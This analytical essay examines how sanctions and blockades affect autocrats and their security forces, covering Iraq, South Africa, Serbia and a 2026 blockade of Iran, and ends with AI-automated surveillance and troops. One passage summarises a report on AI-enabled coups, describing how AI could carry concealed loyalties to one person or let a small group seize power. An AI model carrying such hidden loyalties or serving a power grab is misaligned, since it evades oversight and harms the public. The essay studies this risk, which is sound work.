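Let s be the severity of the sanctions and q the strength of the opposition. When s rises, the price of repression changes for three reasons:

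change in the price of R = poorer citizens (−) + stronger opposition (0 or +) + costlier equipment (+)

Policing costs rise with the strength of the opposition, so poor people, who have fewer resources for resistance, are cheaper to police. Sanctions raise the price of equipment if they cover goods that the police use, but this matters little for a force that needs mainly boots and rifles.

Sanctions could increase or reduce what a ruler must give people to keep them loyal. Economic decline increases it by making people resent the ruler, while patriotic feeling and the hope of a share in the smuggling reduce it.

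The outcome then depends on whether sanctions strengthen the opposition. If they do not, because the opposition is weak or controls no border crossing or port, the dictator's budget grows with the profits from smuggling, repression becomes cheaper, and the dictator buys more power. If sanctions do strengthen the opposition, by giving it smuggling income or a signal of foreign support, the budget can shrink while both prices rise. The dictator then has less power and may fall below the minimum needed to stay in office, although large enough smuggling profits could cancel this effect.

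That result depends on Mertens's assumption that a dictator gains more from smuggling than the treasury loses in taxes, on the grounds that most autocrats depend little on income tax. The assumption is plausible when enforcement is weak, but not when very little gets through, as in the last row of the sugar example. Mertens accepts that it did not hold in Haiti. In 1993 the United Nations added an oil and arms embargo, enforcement improved, and the military rulers signed an agreement to let the elected president return. They broke it after the UN lifted the sanctions too early. The Haitian opposition had gained nothing from smuggling, so sanctions that cut deeply enough into a dictator's own income can weaken the dictator without strengthening the opposition.

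The model also assumes that the dictator cannot directly change the strength of the opposition. Mertens admits that this does not fit Saddam Hussein of Iraq, who had killed or driven out most of the people who might have led an opposition.

### A model in which the ruler makes things worse

Some rulers make the effects of sanctions on the public worse. Haiti's military government seized medicine and humanitarian fuel, abandoned immunisation programmes and destroyed part of the country's agricultural infrastructure. Oechslin built a model to explain such behaviour, in which a ruling elite cuts public services because poverty makes revolt too expensive.

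Citizens' income in the model is A × G. G stands for public services such as roads and courts, and A for productivity, which sanctions reduce by making foreign inputs dearer. A revolt always succeeds and brings democracy from the next period onwards, but the turmoil destroys a fixed amount of public services, d, while it lasts. Citizens therefore compare a loss now with a gain later. They stay quiet if

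ln(G / (G − d)) ≥ the discounted gain from democracy.

The left side is the immediate cost of revolt. The logarithm (ln) reflects the idea that losing a dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one. The term A cancels out of the left side because sanctions reduce income by the same proportion with or without a revolt. But sanctions raise the right side, because democracy would end them.

The ruler responds by cutting G. If d is 2 and G is 10, a revolt costs citizens a fifth of their income for a time, and the left side is 0.22. If the ruler cuts G to 4, it costs them half their income, and the left side rises to 0.69. Cutting services also makes democracy more attractive, but in the model the cost of revolt rises faster than the gain, so citizens never revolt, however severe the sanctions.

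This strategy also reduces the elite's own income, because the elite lives on taxes from the economy it is helping to ruin. If sanctions are severe enough, it prefers exile and leaves as soon as a foreign government offers it a safe and comfortable refuge. If its reputation becomes so bad that no government will take it in, it stays for good, and the sender lifts the sanctions because they no longer serve a purpose. Oechslin counts 57 attempts to democratise autocracies with sanctions between 1914 and 2000. In 37 of them, the sender gave up without achieving even part of its aim, after six years on average.

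The prediction that citizens never revolt depends on how far a ruler can cut public services. In an earlier version of the model, presented by Oechslin in 2011, services cannot fall below a certain level. Once they reach it, the ruler cannot make revolt any harder, and tougher sanctions do lead to revolt. Moderate sanctions are the worst choice in this version because they lead the ruler to cut services without threatening the ruler's position. Both versions imply that sanctions should be severe or not used at all, but they differ on how the ruler leaves power.

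Neither version of Oechslin's model includes an army that fights for the ruler, although the earlier one allows a revolt to fail. The later version also leaves out external revenue, so the elite loses income if it ruins the country. A ruler with oil money and loyal troops would be under less pressure to go into exile than the elite in the model.

It is also hard to prove that a ruler damaged public services on purpose, because a bankrupt government neglects clinics too. In Haiti, the seizure of medicine is better evidence of intent than the decay of the roads.

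### Iraq from 1990 to 2003

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait. Mertens cites observers who thought the sanctions might have cut the country's revenues by 90%. By 1993, prices were roughly forty times as high as in August 1990. Estimates of national income in those years are unreliable, but most show income per head falling by well over half. Sanctions were not the only cause, because bombing in the 1991 Gulf War had also wrecked power stations and water works.

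Iraq's government rationed flour, rice, sugar, cooking oil and other staples at very low prices. Rationing prevented famine and made most families dependent on the state. According to Oechslin, many middle-class Iraqis held two or three jobs and still could not manage without their rations. A diplomat quoted by The New York Times in 1998 considered the middle class the only possible source of opposition outside the army, and said it had been destroyed. The government seems to have directed food away from its opponents, and it imposed its own embargo on about 3.1 million people in the Kurdish north.

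In August 1991 the Security Council offered to let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine. Saddam Hussein did not take up such an offer until 1996. Mertens takes this as a sign that poverty was useful to Saddam. He had other reasons to refuse, since the UN would control the money and the suffering of civilians was his best argument for ending the sanctions altogether. Whichever explanation is right, he could wait five years because the hunger did not reach the people who protected him.

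Under the oil-for-food programme that followed, Iraq sold over $64 billion worth of oil through an account that the UN controlled. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), a summary of the UN's own investigation, credits the programme with reversing a serious food crisis. It also estimates the regime's illicit income:

- Oil smuggled outside the programme was worth $10.99 billion, just under the $11 billion that people often quote.
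- Surcharges and kickbacks within the programme brought in about $1.8 billion. Frontline, an Indian magazine, gives the breakdown: $228.8 million from companies that bought oil and $1.55 billion from 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold humanitarian supplies.

The Central Intelligence Agency had reached almost the same totals in 2004, $10.9 billion from smuggling and $1.7 billion from kickbacks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The kickbacks caused the greater scandal, even though they brought in much less. Thousands of trucks crossed Iraq's borders with little or no inspection, because UN inspectors were responsible only for goods within the programme. Most of the trade that Mertens describes went through Jordan, Turkey and the region around Basra. Stopping it would have required the cooperation of neighbouring governments, some of which were profiting from it.

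Iraq's security services, army and loyal clans prospered on this trade, but some insiders still defected. Two of Saddam Hussein's sons-in-law, one of whom had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. They returned six months later, and the regime had them killed. The defections did not spread to the forces around Saddam, who stayed in power until the invasion of 2003.

The same sanctions worked much better as denial. Both Oechslin and Mertens conclude that the sanctions limited Iraq's military power, even though the regime tried to smuggle in weapons technology. Smuggled petrol and cigarettes could keep a security service content, but rebuilding a modern army required specialised goods that were harder to buy.

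### How many civilians die?

When rulers shield themselves and their security forces from sanctions, more of the harm falls on people who have no say in policy, and some of them die. In *Effects of International Sanctions on Age-Specific Mortality* (The Lancet Global Health, 2025), Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot tried to estimate these deaths globally, using death rates by age group for 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. One of their methods compares sanctioned countries with unsanctioned ones, giving more weight to those that are otherwise similar. Another looks at whether death rates change after sanctions begin.

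One study associates unilateral sanctions (those without a UN mandate) with about 564,000 deaths a year, with a margin of error from 368,000 to 761,000. That is similar to the toll of armed conflict. Young children account for about half the deaths. The study found no statistically clear effect for UN sanctions.

The study may suffer from selection bias, because a coup, a civil war or a corrupt ruler can both raise death rates and bring on sanctions. Its methods reduce this bias but cannot remove it if the trouble does not show up in the data beforehand. Many poor countries also lack complete death registers, so their mortality figures are partly estimates. The total is best read as evidence that broad economic sanctions can kill on a large scale, though the exact number is much less certain.

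Estimates of deaths from sanctions can be very wrong, as they were in Iraq. Mertens repeats a widely quoted figure of 500,000 deaths from sanctions there between 1990 and 1997. In *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq*, Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli (2017) compared the survey behind the claim of a huge rise in child deaths with several surveys taken after the invasion. The later surveys showed no such rise, and Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the earlier data. A regime that blames foreigners for its people's suffering has a reason to exaggerate that suffering, even while it profits from the trade that causes it.

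### Sanctions on the people around the ruler

Asset freezes and travel bans on individuals are supposed to hurt the elite directly, so that the ruler can't shield them. Wong and colleagues model how a ruler responds. In their model, the ruler decides how much power to share with an elite that may be loyal or merely opportunistic. Members of the elite can then serve the ruler, walk away or attempt a coup, and sanctions hurt only those who serve.

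A ruler who distrusts the elite responds to sanctions by giving it less power. This makes a coup harder but weakens repression, so more of the elite defect and an uprising is more likely to succeed. A ruler who trusts the elite may instead give it more power to put down protests once sanctions become severe. That lowers the risk from protests but raises the risk of a coup. Sanctions on individuals reduce the ruler's chance of survival in both cases, though by less when the elite is loyal.

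The evidence is two cases chosen to illustrate the model. In Eritrea, where a shared war of liberation binds the elite together, sanctions did not lead to a mass uprising, but senior officers supported a failed coup attempt in 2013. The regime let people on the sanctions lists smuggle goods to keep them loyal, so even sanctions on individuals left it a way to shield its supporters. In Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro distrusted the officers around him and moved them from post to post. Hugo Carvajal, who had headed military intelligence for ten years, broke with him, and large protests took place in 2019 and 2024. None of this removed Maduro from power, and much of it had other causes, such as the economic crisis and election fraud.

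The model also assumes that the sender stops punishing people who leave the regime. If officials expect to stay on the sanctions list whatever they do, sanctions give them no reason to defect and may even tie them more closely to the ruler, who is then the only person able to protect their wealth.

### South Africa and Serbia

South Africa is the best-known case in which insulation failed. The white minority government lost access to foreign credit in 1985, when Chase Manhattan and other banks refused to renew their loans, and it froze repayments on about $14 billion of debt. Two weeks later, leading businessmen flew to Zambia to meet the African National Congress (ANC), the banned liberation movement. They depended on foreign capital and markets, and unlike smugglers they could not profit from isolation. White South Africans could also vote. President F. W. de Klerk released Nelson Mandela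 and began negotiations, and in a March 1992 referendum 69% of white voters supported continuing them. De Klerk's side had warned that a "no" vote would bring back sanctions and isolation.

Research that Mertens cites found that sanctions also helped black anti-apartheid groups to organise, which is when his model predicts sanctions will work. But Philip Levy (1999), in *Sanctions on South Africa: What Did They Do?*, gives more weight to black political resistance, the growing cost of apartheid and the collapse of the Soviet bloc, which made the ANC seem less dangerous to white voters, than to sanctions. Sanctions probably strengthened an existing case for negotiation, especially among business owners, and would have achieved much less without the resistance inside the country.

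Serbia is a harder test for the model. In his October 2000 paper, Mertens treated Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, as a ruler whom sanctions had strengthened, but Milošević lost power that same month. The description of smuggling and patronage was accurate for most of the 1990s, but the opposition had since become much stronger. It had won control of many cities in local elections, and foreign governments gave it money and training. From late 1999 the European Union also sent heating oil to opposition-run towns such as Niš and Pirot, so the relief from sanctions went to Milošević's opponents.

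Milošević lost a presidential election in September 2000 and tried to deny it. Coal miners went on strike, and on 5 October hundreds of thousands of people filled Belgrade. Most of the police did not use serious force. The opposition leader Zoran Đinđić had met the commander of the main special police unit the night before, and the commander had promised that his men would not intervene. NATO's bombing and the loss of control over Kosovo in 1999 had also damaged Milošević, so nobody can say how much of his fall was due to sanctions.

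White South Africans expected to keep their property and vote after apartheid, and Serbian police officers could hope to keep their jobs under a new president. Iraqi officers had no election result to point to and no opposition leader in Baghdad to make such a bargain with.

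## What has the 2026 naval blockade done to Iran's rulers and soldiers?

Iran ships its oil by sea, and since July 2026 the US Navy has stopped almost all of those shipments. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, could smuggle oil out of Iraq by truck. Few rulers of a large oil state have lost so much external revenue so quickly, and Iran's rulers still depend on people who expect to be paid for putting down protests.

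The most important of these people belong to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards), a force separate from the regular army that answers directly to the supreme leader, the cleric who heads the state. The Guards had about 190,000 active personnel in 2024, according to *Institutional Attrition and Coercive Resilience* (2026). One of their branches, the Basij militia, specialises in suppressing protest.

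### From the January killings to the second blockade

Iran began 2026 in an economic crisis that had set off the largest protests in its recent history. Government forces ended the protests with mass shootings that killed thousands of people on 8 and 9 January, as the Washington Examiner's *Iran faces financial death blow because of war* (2026) reports. On 28 February, US and Israeli forces attacked Iran. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and maimed his son Mojtaba, who succeeded him, as Nakhoul reports in *After six months, the Iran war has reached its endgame* (2026). The main fighting lasted 40 days.

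The first blockade ran from 13 April to 18 June, according to *Q&A on Blockade 2.0* (Brooks, 2026). Ma (2026) reports in *Top Iranian officials admitted to the supreme leader* that the navy redirected 139 ships and disabled nine in that time. The blockade ended with a memorandum of understanding, under which Iran was to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and both sides were to extend their ceasefire. Fighting over the strait soon resumed, and the United States restored the blockade on 14 July. By 28 November, the second blockade had lasted 137 days. In November the United States also set up a task force to restrict the movement of weapons and sanctioned goods across Iran's land borders and the Caspian Sea.

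### How much money has Iran lost?

Iran's central bank governor, Abdolnaser Hemmati, said in August that the country was essentially no longer exporting oil, according to Axios' *5 ways Iran's economy is wilting under Trump's pressure* (2026). He had little reason to exaggerate. Kpler, which tracks cargoes, found that tankers loaded over 80% less crude in August than a year earlier (Fortune, 2026). Both can be true because a loaded tanker can stay in the Gulf as floating storage.

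The most widely quoted estimate of the loss comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which enforces the blockade. He said on 16 October that the blockade had prevented at least $25 billion in crude exports. This looks too high for the second blockade alone. In April, Arab News' *How long can Iran's war-devastated economy defy the Hormuz blockade?* put the value of Iran's crude exports at $139 million a day. At that rate, the 94 days from 14 July to 16 October would have cost Iran about $13 billion, and both blockades together about $22 billion. Cooper either counted both blockades or assumed a much higher oil price.

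If Cooper counted both, the total includes oil that Iran sold later. During the first blockade the navy let empty tankers into the Gulf, and Iran used them to store oil it could not ship, which it sold after the June memorandum. The semi-official Fars news agency said $7.5 billion in oil revenue reached the central bank in the first four months of the Iranian year, which began on 21 March. That was close to the budget's projection, according to Middle East Eye's *Iran reports $7.5bn in oil revenues amid US naval blockade* (2026).

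Buyers also pay for the oil some time after it arrives. Most of the last cargoes to leave before 14 July went to China, and Ma's *Iran is running out of money and can't even pay its troops* (2026) reports that payments for them could continue until December. The treasury's income has therefore fallen less sharply than the export figures suggest.

Ma reports in *'We have no money.'* (2026) that the government has sharply cut ordinary Iranians' subsidies for food, fuel and electricity. The state electricity company has begun rolling blackouts, and seven of the 31 provinces receive smaller supplies of cheap flour and bread. By late November a dollar cost 2.99 million rials. Reuters' *Iran says it is prepared to withstand US blockade* (2026) reports that consumer prices in October were 88.7% higher than a year before.

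Iran still trades despite the blockade. Its first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said in November that the government was not worried about the blockade because much more cargo was now arriving across other borders, but he gave no figures. President Masoud Pezeshkian had estimated in August that trade was down by 25% to 35%. That is surprisingly little for a country that normally sends more than 90% of its trade through the strait, though the estimate may include the weeks between the two blockades.

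### Bombs or blockade?

Some of this damage began before the blockade, and some before the war. Inflation had reached 68% in February, and food prices had risen by 110% in a year. The war then stopped most oil shipments six weeks before the blockade did. Between 28 February and 10 March, only three loaded vessels left Iran through the strait, according to the energy consultancy Rystad. Air strikes also damaged power and fuel installations. The head of the Iranian parliament's economic commission cited that damage when he warned of fuel and heating shortages this winter, so cold homes and blackouts cannot be blamed on the blockade alone.

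The exchange rate gives a better idea of the blockade's own effect. In early March, during the bombing, the rial rose by 13%, probably because the central bank or a foreign government was supporting it. It fell sharply as soon as the first blockade began in April. Brooks, an economist who had campaigned for a blockade, says the loss of export income then choked off imports, and shortages and very high inflation followed within a few months.

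Some Iranians who deal with the economy also consider the blockade worse than the bombing. The head of the Iran-China Joint Chamber of Commerce warned in August that the blockade would hurt the economy far more than the war, according to Fortune (2026). President Pezeshkian said on television in November that the "economic war" was much harder than one fought with missiles. With inflation at 89%, he has an obvious interest in blaming foreigners, but he also said "We have no money", which governments don't usually announce for effect.

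### Whom does the government still pay?

In the same October statement, Cooper said the Guards were not paying their troops, and that allied militias in the region were withholding wages to send money back to the Guards. If true, this would be the blockade's most important effect, because it would mean the regime had failed to shield the force that protects it. The evidence varies widely between groups.

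- Civil servants and pensioners: they have the best-documented losses. State workers and pensioners have gone without pay, and retired government employees held protests in the autumn because they had not received their full pensions. Iranian media covered these protests.
- Iraqi militias allied with Iran: most fighters in three of them had received nothing for at least two months by early November, according to Hussein (2026), in *Iran's Financial Woes Hit Iraqi Militia Paychecks*, who cites five sources in Iraq. A minority of the fighters are on the Iraqi state's payroll, and they still received their wages.
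- Police and regular army: police special units received their wages late in March, for the third time that year, and some army personnel had gone unpaid for a second month. The source is Iran International's *Pay delays hit Iran security units as morale declines* (2026), from an outlet hostile to the government. All this happened before the first blockade.
- The Guards: Cooper's claim still lacks independent confirmation. Sarah Lerch Zilberberg, a researcher on Iran, said the opposite a few days earlier. In an interview summarised in The Yeshiva World's *REGIME IN PANIC*, she said that the organisations needed to suppress unrest still received money, some of it from property, cryptocurrency and crime, while teachers at times went unpaid.

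Hussein's report therefore supports what Cooper said about the militias but does not settle whether the Guards are going without pay. Michael Knights, an analyst at a risk consultancy, also told Al Jazeera that he thinks some Iraqi militiamen are paid late while their leaders send money abroad to help Iran and its allies. Dominican Republic Post carries the Al Jazeera article as *Iran denies collapse is close* (2026). In it, Iranian authorities reject the claim that they can no longer support their allies but admit that sanctions and war have caused financial difficulties. Hemmati, the central bank governor, had said two months earlier that the oil exports had stopped. He now went further than the other authorities and called talk of economic collapse an "illusion", according to Iranian state-owned Press TV's *Iran's cenbank chief rejects claims of economic collapse as 'illusion'* (2026).

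A rough calculation gives some reason to think the government can afford to pay the Guards. Suppose each of their 190,000 members earned $200 a month, an invented figure. Six months of wages would cost about $230 million, or 3% of the $7.5 billion in oil revenue that Iran reported for the spring and early summer. The government also pays wages in rials, which its central bank can create. It is more likely to run short of goods for soldiers to buy than of money to pay them. A soldier whose pay had not changed since October 2025 could buy about half as much with it a year later.

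The Guards could plausibly still be short of cash. Middle East Forum's *Tax Increase in Iran to Finance the IRGC and Religious Institutions* describes a draft budget for the year from March 2026 that would have sent most oil exports directly to them. In a normal year this arrangement protects the Guards from the treasury's troubles, but in a blockade it would leave them with oil they cannot ship. Education ministry clerks, by contrast, would be paid, if at all, in newly printed rials.

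### Desertion, refusal and a split at the top

Nearly all reports of soldiers and police refusing orders date from before the blockade. During the January protests, the Norway-based rights group Hengaw said that some security personnel had refused to fire and that Guard units were hunting them down, according to Ynetnews' *Iran puts 'missile cities' on highest alert since war*. A senior Iranian official said at the time that Ali Khamenei was relying on the Guards because he thought the risk of defection among them was "almost nonexistent". Other forces had seen defections in the past. The killings of 8 and 9 January suggest Khamenei had judged the Guards correctly.

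In March, during the bombing, Iran International reported that about 350 police had left their posts at one base and that absence in some units approached 90%. Nobody outside could check these figures. Some police who had not received their wages also refused to attend pro-government rallies. Low oil income was probably not the main cause of the pay delays, because Israeli cyberattacks had hit Iranian banks and an air strike had hit a Bank Sepah data centre. Some commanders also accused the Guards of exploiting Bank Sepah's financial crisis to weaken the police.

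Fear of the bombs also kept police away from their posts. In Liberties' *Interviews with the Riot Police in Iran* (2026), a riot police officer said that many colleagues had died in the strikes and that nearly all the rest had left their bases and spread out among hospitals and shopping malls. He was angry and afraid, but still in the force.

Since July, no comparable reports with names, places or numbers have come from inside Iran's security forces. People in public and private jobs have announced on social media that they are quitting because of low pay. In Sistan and Baluchestan in the southeast, separatist militants have stepped up their attacks and killed at least eight members of the security forces. The state has fought these militants for decades, and their attacks are little evidence of whether its own troops will obey.

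The clearest split so far was among officials during the first blockade. Ma describes it, citing Iranian officials who spoke to The New York Times. Pragmatists wanted to accept the June memorandum, hardliners wanted to keep fighting, and Mojtaba Khamenei hesitated. Pezeshkian told him that the blockade was crippling the country and threatened to resign if Khamenei refused the deal. The head of the central bank warned in a letter that Iran could not sell enough oil by other routes and would run out of critical food and medical supplies by late August. Khamenei approved the memorandum, although he said he opposed it "on principle".

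The blockade coerced Iran's rulers directly, in about two months, and no soldier had to choose sides. Robert Pape would not have credited economic pressure with the result, because the United States and Israel had bombed Iran until April and could do so again. The officials themselves, however, give the blockade a large share of the credit. Khamenei conceded a waterway and a ceasefire but remained in office.

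The disagreement has continued in public. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 28, 2026* (2026), Khamenei's Telegram account warned officials on 28 August against discussing the poor state of the economy, and Pezeshkian discussed it in a broadcast shortly afterwards. Both men want the Islamic Republic to survive, but they disagree over what to concede for peace. By then the leadership had united around a hard core of generals and clerics, according to Arab News' *6 months on, Iran's leaders are defying the US* (2026).

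### A forecast for the autumn

On 17 August, Miad Maleki, a former US Treasury official, predicted that the economic shock could reach the elite and destabilise the regime within two to three months. He works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours strong pressure on Iran. *US Navy blockade has caused Iran's oil exports to crater* (Reyes, 2026) gives the reasoning. Iran pays its troops, officials and industrial workers in cycles, and about 60% of the money comes from oil exports. Large payments would come due in the autumn, when the oil money had run down. By this reasoning, the regime could ignore ordinary citizens' hardship but would change its attitude once the Guards and the wealthy began to complain.

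Maleki's three-month forecast period began on 17 August and ended on 17 November. The forecast was right about the budget, because the government ran short of money in the autumn and left state workers and pensioners unpaid. We have only Cooper's word that the shock also reached the soldiers. The predicted change of attitude did not come. Iran instead stepped up its attacks on commercial ships in the Gulf, and its officials talked of breaking the blockade with a large convoy of tankers.

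The regime also has not become visibly less stable. Bakers have protested over flour shortages, and retirees and trade unions have marched, some with slogans against the regime. But the protests are smaller than those of January, and experts Ma cites in late November do not think they threaten the government's hold on power. Officials have tolerated protests about living conditions, and a deputy interior minister called the workers' demands natural. Tolerating these protests lets the government avoid testing whether its police would shoot hungry pensioners.

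Maleki's forecast was right about the money but has so far been wrong about the politics. Payments for old cargoes may have lasted longer than expected, in which case the forecast can't be properly tested until the winter. However, delay is an easy excuse for a failed forecast, and others have also failed so far. In March some analysts expected Tehran to become unable to pay the Guards, with defections to follow. Zineb Riboua of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, disagreed: "they will make sure they get paid". Nine months later, that remains the better prediction. It is too early to judge a forecast made in September by Jacob Nagel, a former Israeli national security adviser, who said that six to nine months of economic pressure could bring Iranians back onto the streets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's economy may fuel popular uprising within nine months, expert says*.

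### Does the pressure need longer?

Brooks considers slowness the greatest weakness of a blockade and thinks the first one ended just as it reached its full effect. The second began after Iran had refilled its accounts, and the last oil payments have only now come due. The Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) takes a similar view. It says the 1980s war with Iraq shaped Iran's leaders, who will fight before they give in, but that time is not on their side. Soldiers may also desert suddenly once enough of them expect others to, so a lack of desertions in November is weak evidence that they will stay in the spring.

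The other reading is that the armed core can outlast the blockade because households absorb the losses. Bijan Khajehpour, a consultant on Iran, calls them "shock absorbers" because they eat less, take second jobs, sell what they own and live on help from relatives, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. In the same article, Hamidreza Azizi of the Clingendael think tank thinks the home front may prove the most dangerous front for the regime. Both can be right if households can absorb only so much, but nobody knows how much that is.

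The second reading currently has more support, at least on whether the rulers will fall. Its supporters can explain why teachers and pensioners lose their income first, and why nearly five months of blockade have produced no confirmed mutiny. The January killings probably strengthen it too, because Guards who shot thousands of protesters, unlike the Serbian police in 2000, have to expect trials or revenge if the regime falls, and they may well prefer bad pay to that. The case for patience is stronger if the aim is another concession like the one in June, which the rulers could make and survive.

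The United States may also run out of time. Nakhoul reports that Tehran is betting that President Trump will not punish the countries that sustain its economy, above all China and India. Iran's leaders have also counted on American fatigue since the Republicans lost the midterm elections in November, according to *Tehran vows to bust US blockade*, an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post. Khalil reports in *The Iran Blockade Moved From Warning to Enforcement This Week* (2026) that Trump has put off a decision on Iran until January. A week after the postponement, US forces disabled a ship leaving the port of Bandar Abbas, and Iran vowed to break the blockade. If the payments from China stop in December and Washington keeps its ships in place, the Guards will spend the first months of 2027 without that money.

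## What would a ruler with automated police and troops still have to import?

Iran's Revolutionary Guards need pay, food and some confidence that the regime will last, while cameras and drones need electricity, parts and repairs. Replacing people with machines may give a country that imposes sanctions more influence, depending on how much of the work of soldiers and police the machines can do and which parts the ruler has to buy abroad.

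### What machines do now, and what still takes people

Automation has gone furthest in surveillance. Moscow's network links more than 287,000 cameras, according to a camera-company director quoted by Polina Krachun (2026) in *Нейросети наблюдают за парками и музеями*. Vesti.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц* (2026) reports that the mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said in August that face recognition had identified over 30,000 offenders. Sobyanin was heading the governing party's election list at the time and had reason to boast, but he gave the police most of the credit for the fall in crime.

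Cameras find people, but officers still have to go and arrest or warn them. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a system in Hangzhou, China, that matched a man in the street to a known fugitive. Officers arrested him within 17 minutes. After China's protests of November 2022, the authorities traced even demonstrators who had covered their faces, and visited them at home to warn them.

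The best evidence on whether such systems replace police comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinese local governments. A year after a police department bought face-recognition software, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The software also seems to have reduced unrest. Some weather makes protests more likely, so the study compared how much that weather increased unrest in places with more and less of the software. Where police had one standard deviation more software than average, the effect was a quarter smaller. Where they had also bought more cameras, it was half as large, but cameras without the software made no difference.

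Predictive policing software, which flags people who might cause trouble, has changed officers' decisions more than the number of officers a government needs. Police in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, had orders to follow their system's alerts without question, even though early versions wrongly classed some people as dangerous. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in a 2023 interview with J. J. Gould that tens of thousands of security officers carried out this policing.

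*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems from authoritarian and democratic countries, including the one in Xinjiang. Over-reliance on automation was among its most frequent findings, according to *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026). Israeli military users of Lavender, which identifies suspected militants, could act on its recommendations without much human review. An officer who stops using his own judgement can still refuse an order, but he may have fewer occasions to ask whether he should.

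Censorship needs fewer people than it used to. Chinese systems scan posts and delete forbidden ones within seconds. But Ryan and colleagues studied more than 100 job advertisements and found that companies still hire people for the political and cultural judgement that software lacks. The researchers expect this need to shrink.

Ukraine, a democracy short of infantry, is the most advanced case of automated armed force. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reports that machines increasingly hold its front line. Its ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). In July an uncrewed boat landed a robot armed with a machine gun on a Russian-held spit, where the robot fired at targets.

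Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that about 95% of ground robots' tasks in one leading brigade are deliveries or evacuations, and only 2% are combat. The robots have mainly replaced soldiers who carried ammunition and stretchers. People still load, steer and repair the robots.

Policing a city also involves different tasks from holding a trench. A drone can kill a protester but cannot handcuff one, search a flat or question a witness. A ruler willing to kill large numbers of people could therefore automate repression sooner than one who prefers arrests.

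### Would a ruler still need loyal soldiers?

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could end a ruler's dependence on other people's cooperation. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could replace anyone who might disobey. The leader might openly build systems that answer to one person. Someone might also hide such a loyalty inside systems that appear to obey the law, or a small group might get sole access to the most capable AI. The report is about systems far more capable than those that now read number plates or carry ammunition, but it describes what would have to happen for the fifth link in the chain, the soldiers' choice, to disappear.

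*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) argues that governments look after people because people produce taxable income and can threaten the government's hold on power. A state that lives on oil already has much less need for that income. A state that lived on AI would have almost no need for it, and automated police and troops would make it harder for people to threaten the government.

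Drago and Laine use research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on two oil states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences mainly by the threats that rulers believe they face. If that is right, a ruler with reliable machines would have little reason to be as generous as Oman's. But Drago and Laine also expect a few companies and states to control AI and the chips, robots and electricity behind it. They see this as a danger to ordinary people, but it would also endanger any ruler who has to buy from those few.

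In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a reply in the *Journal of Democracy*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) dispute how much rulers gain. They argue that software cannot solve a dictator's oldest problem, finding out who is disloyal. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and judges 99% of people correctly. It will catch nearly all of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Police who follow up every alarm waste their time and make enemies, but if they make the system less sensitive, they miss real opponents.

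The data are also unreliable. People who know they are being watched use code words or leave their phones at home, and local officials report whatever pleases their superiors in the capital. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned the Covid health codes of angry bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that better technology cannot change the arithmetic of rare events. If the system flagged one innocent person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the same scan would produce about 100 false alarms, and a small police unit could check them by hand. Their points about evasion and falsified reports are harder to answer, because even a more accurate model is trained on what people choose to reveal. They also accept that AI is good at recognising people whom the police already suspect, which fits the drop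 in unrest that *AI-tocracy* found.

A larger gap in the reply is that it addresses finding opponents, while the Forethought report is mainly about obeying orders. In Iran, cameras did not keep women from defying the dress code or millions of people from joining the January protests, and the regime survived because men fired live ammunition. Anastasopoulos and Lian count this as a failure of technology, and the surveillance did fail. But the men who fired did not need to know who in the crowd was a dissident, and armed drones would not need to know either, so the argument about information gives little reason to think a crowd would be safe from them.

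*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises another objection, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous AI agents might break the law or work against the regime, and automation would leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The first danger is speculative, and the second matters less if the ruler's machines can suppress the unemployed, which is the question in dispute.

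### The inputs, one by one

If the machines became good enough, the ruler would depend on the people who supply them. The table lists what a force of cameras, drones and ground robots needs. The periods are rough estimates for goods in storage or light use, and fighting would shorten most of them.

| Input | Who makes it | How concentrated supply is | How long a stockpile lasts | What can replace it |
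|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for training AI models | Nvidia, Google and a few others design them; TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best | Very | Five years or more | Huawei's chips, or a model that someone else has trained |
| Chips for running models | The same firms for data centres; dozens of firms for the small chips in cameras and drones | Very at the top, little below | Five years or more | Gaming cards, older chips, smaller models |
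| Sensors | Sony, Samsung and OmniVision for ordinary cameras; a few American, French and Chinese firms for heat sensors | Moderately; more for heat sensors | Five to ten years | Phone cameras by day, little at night |
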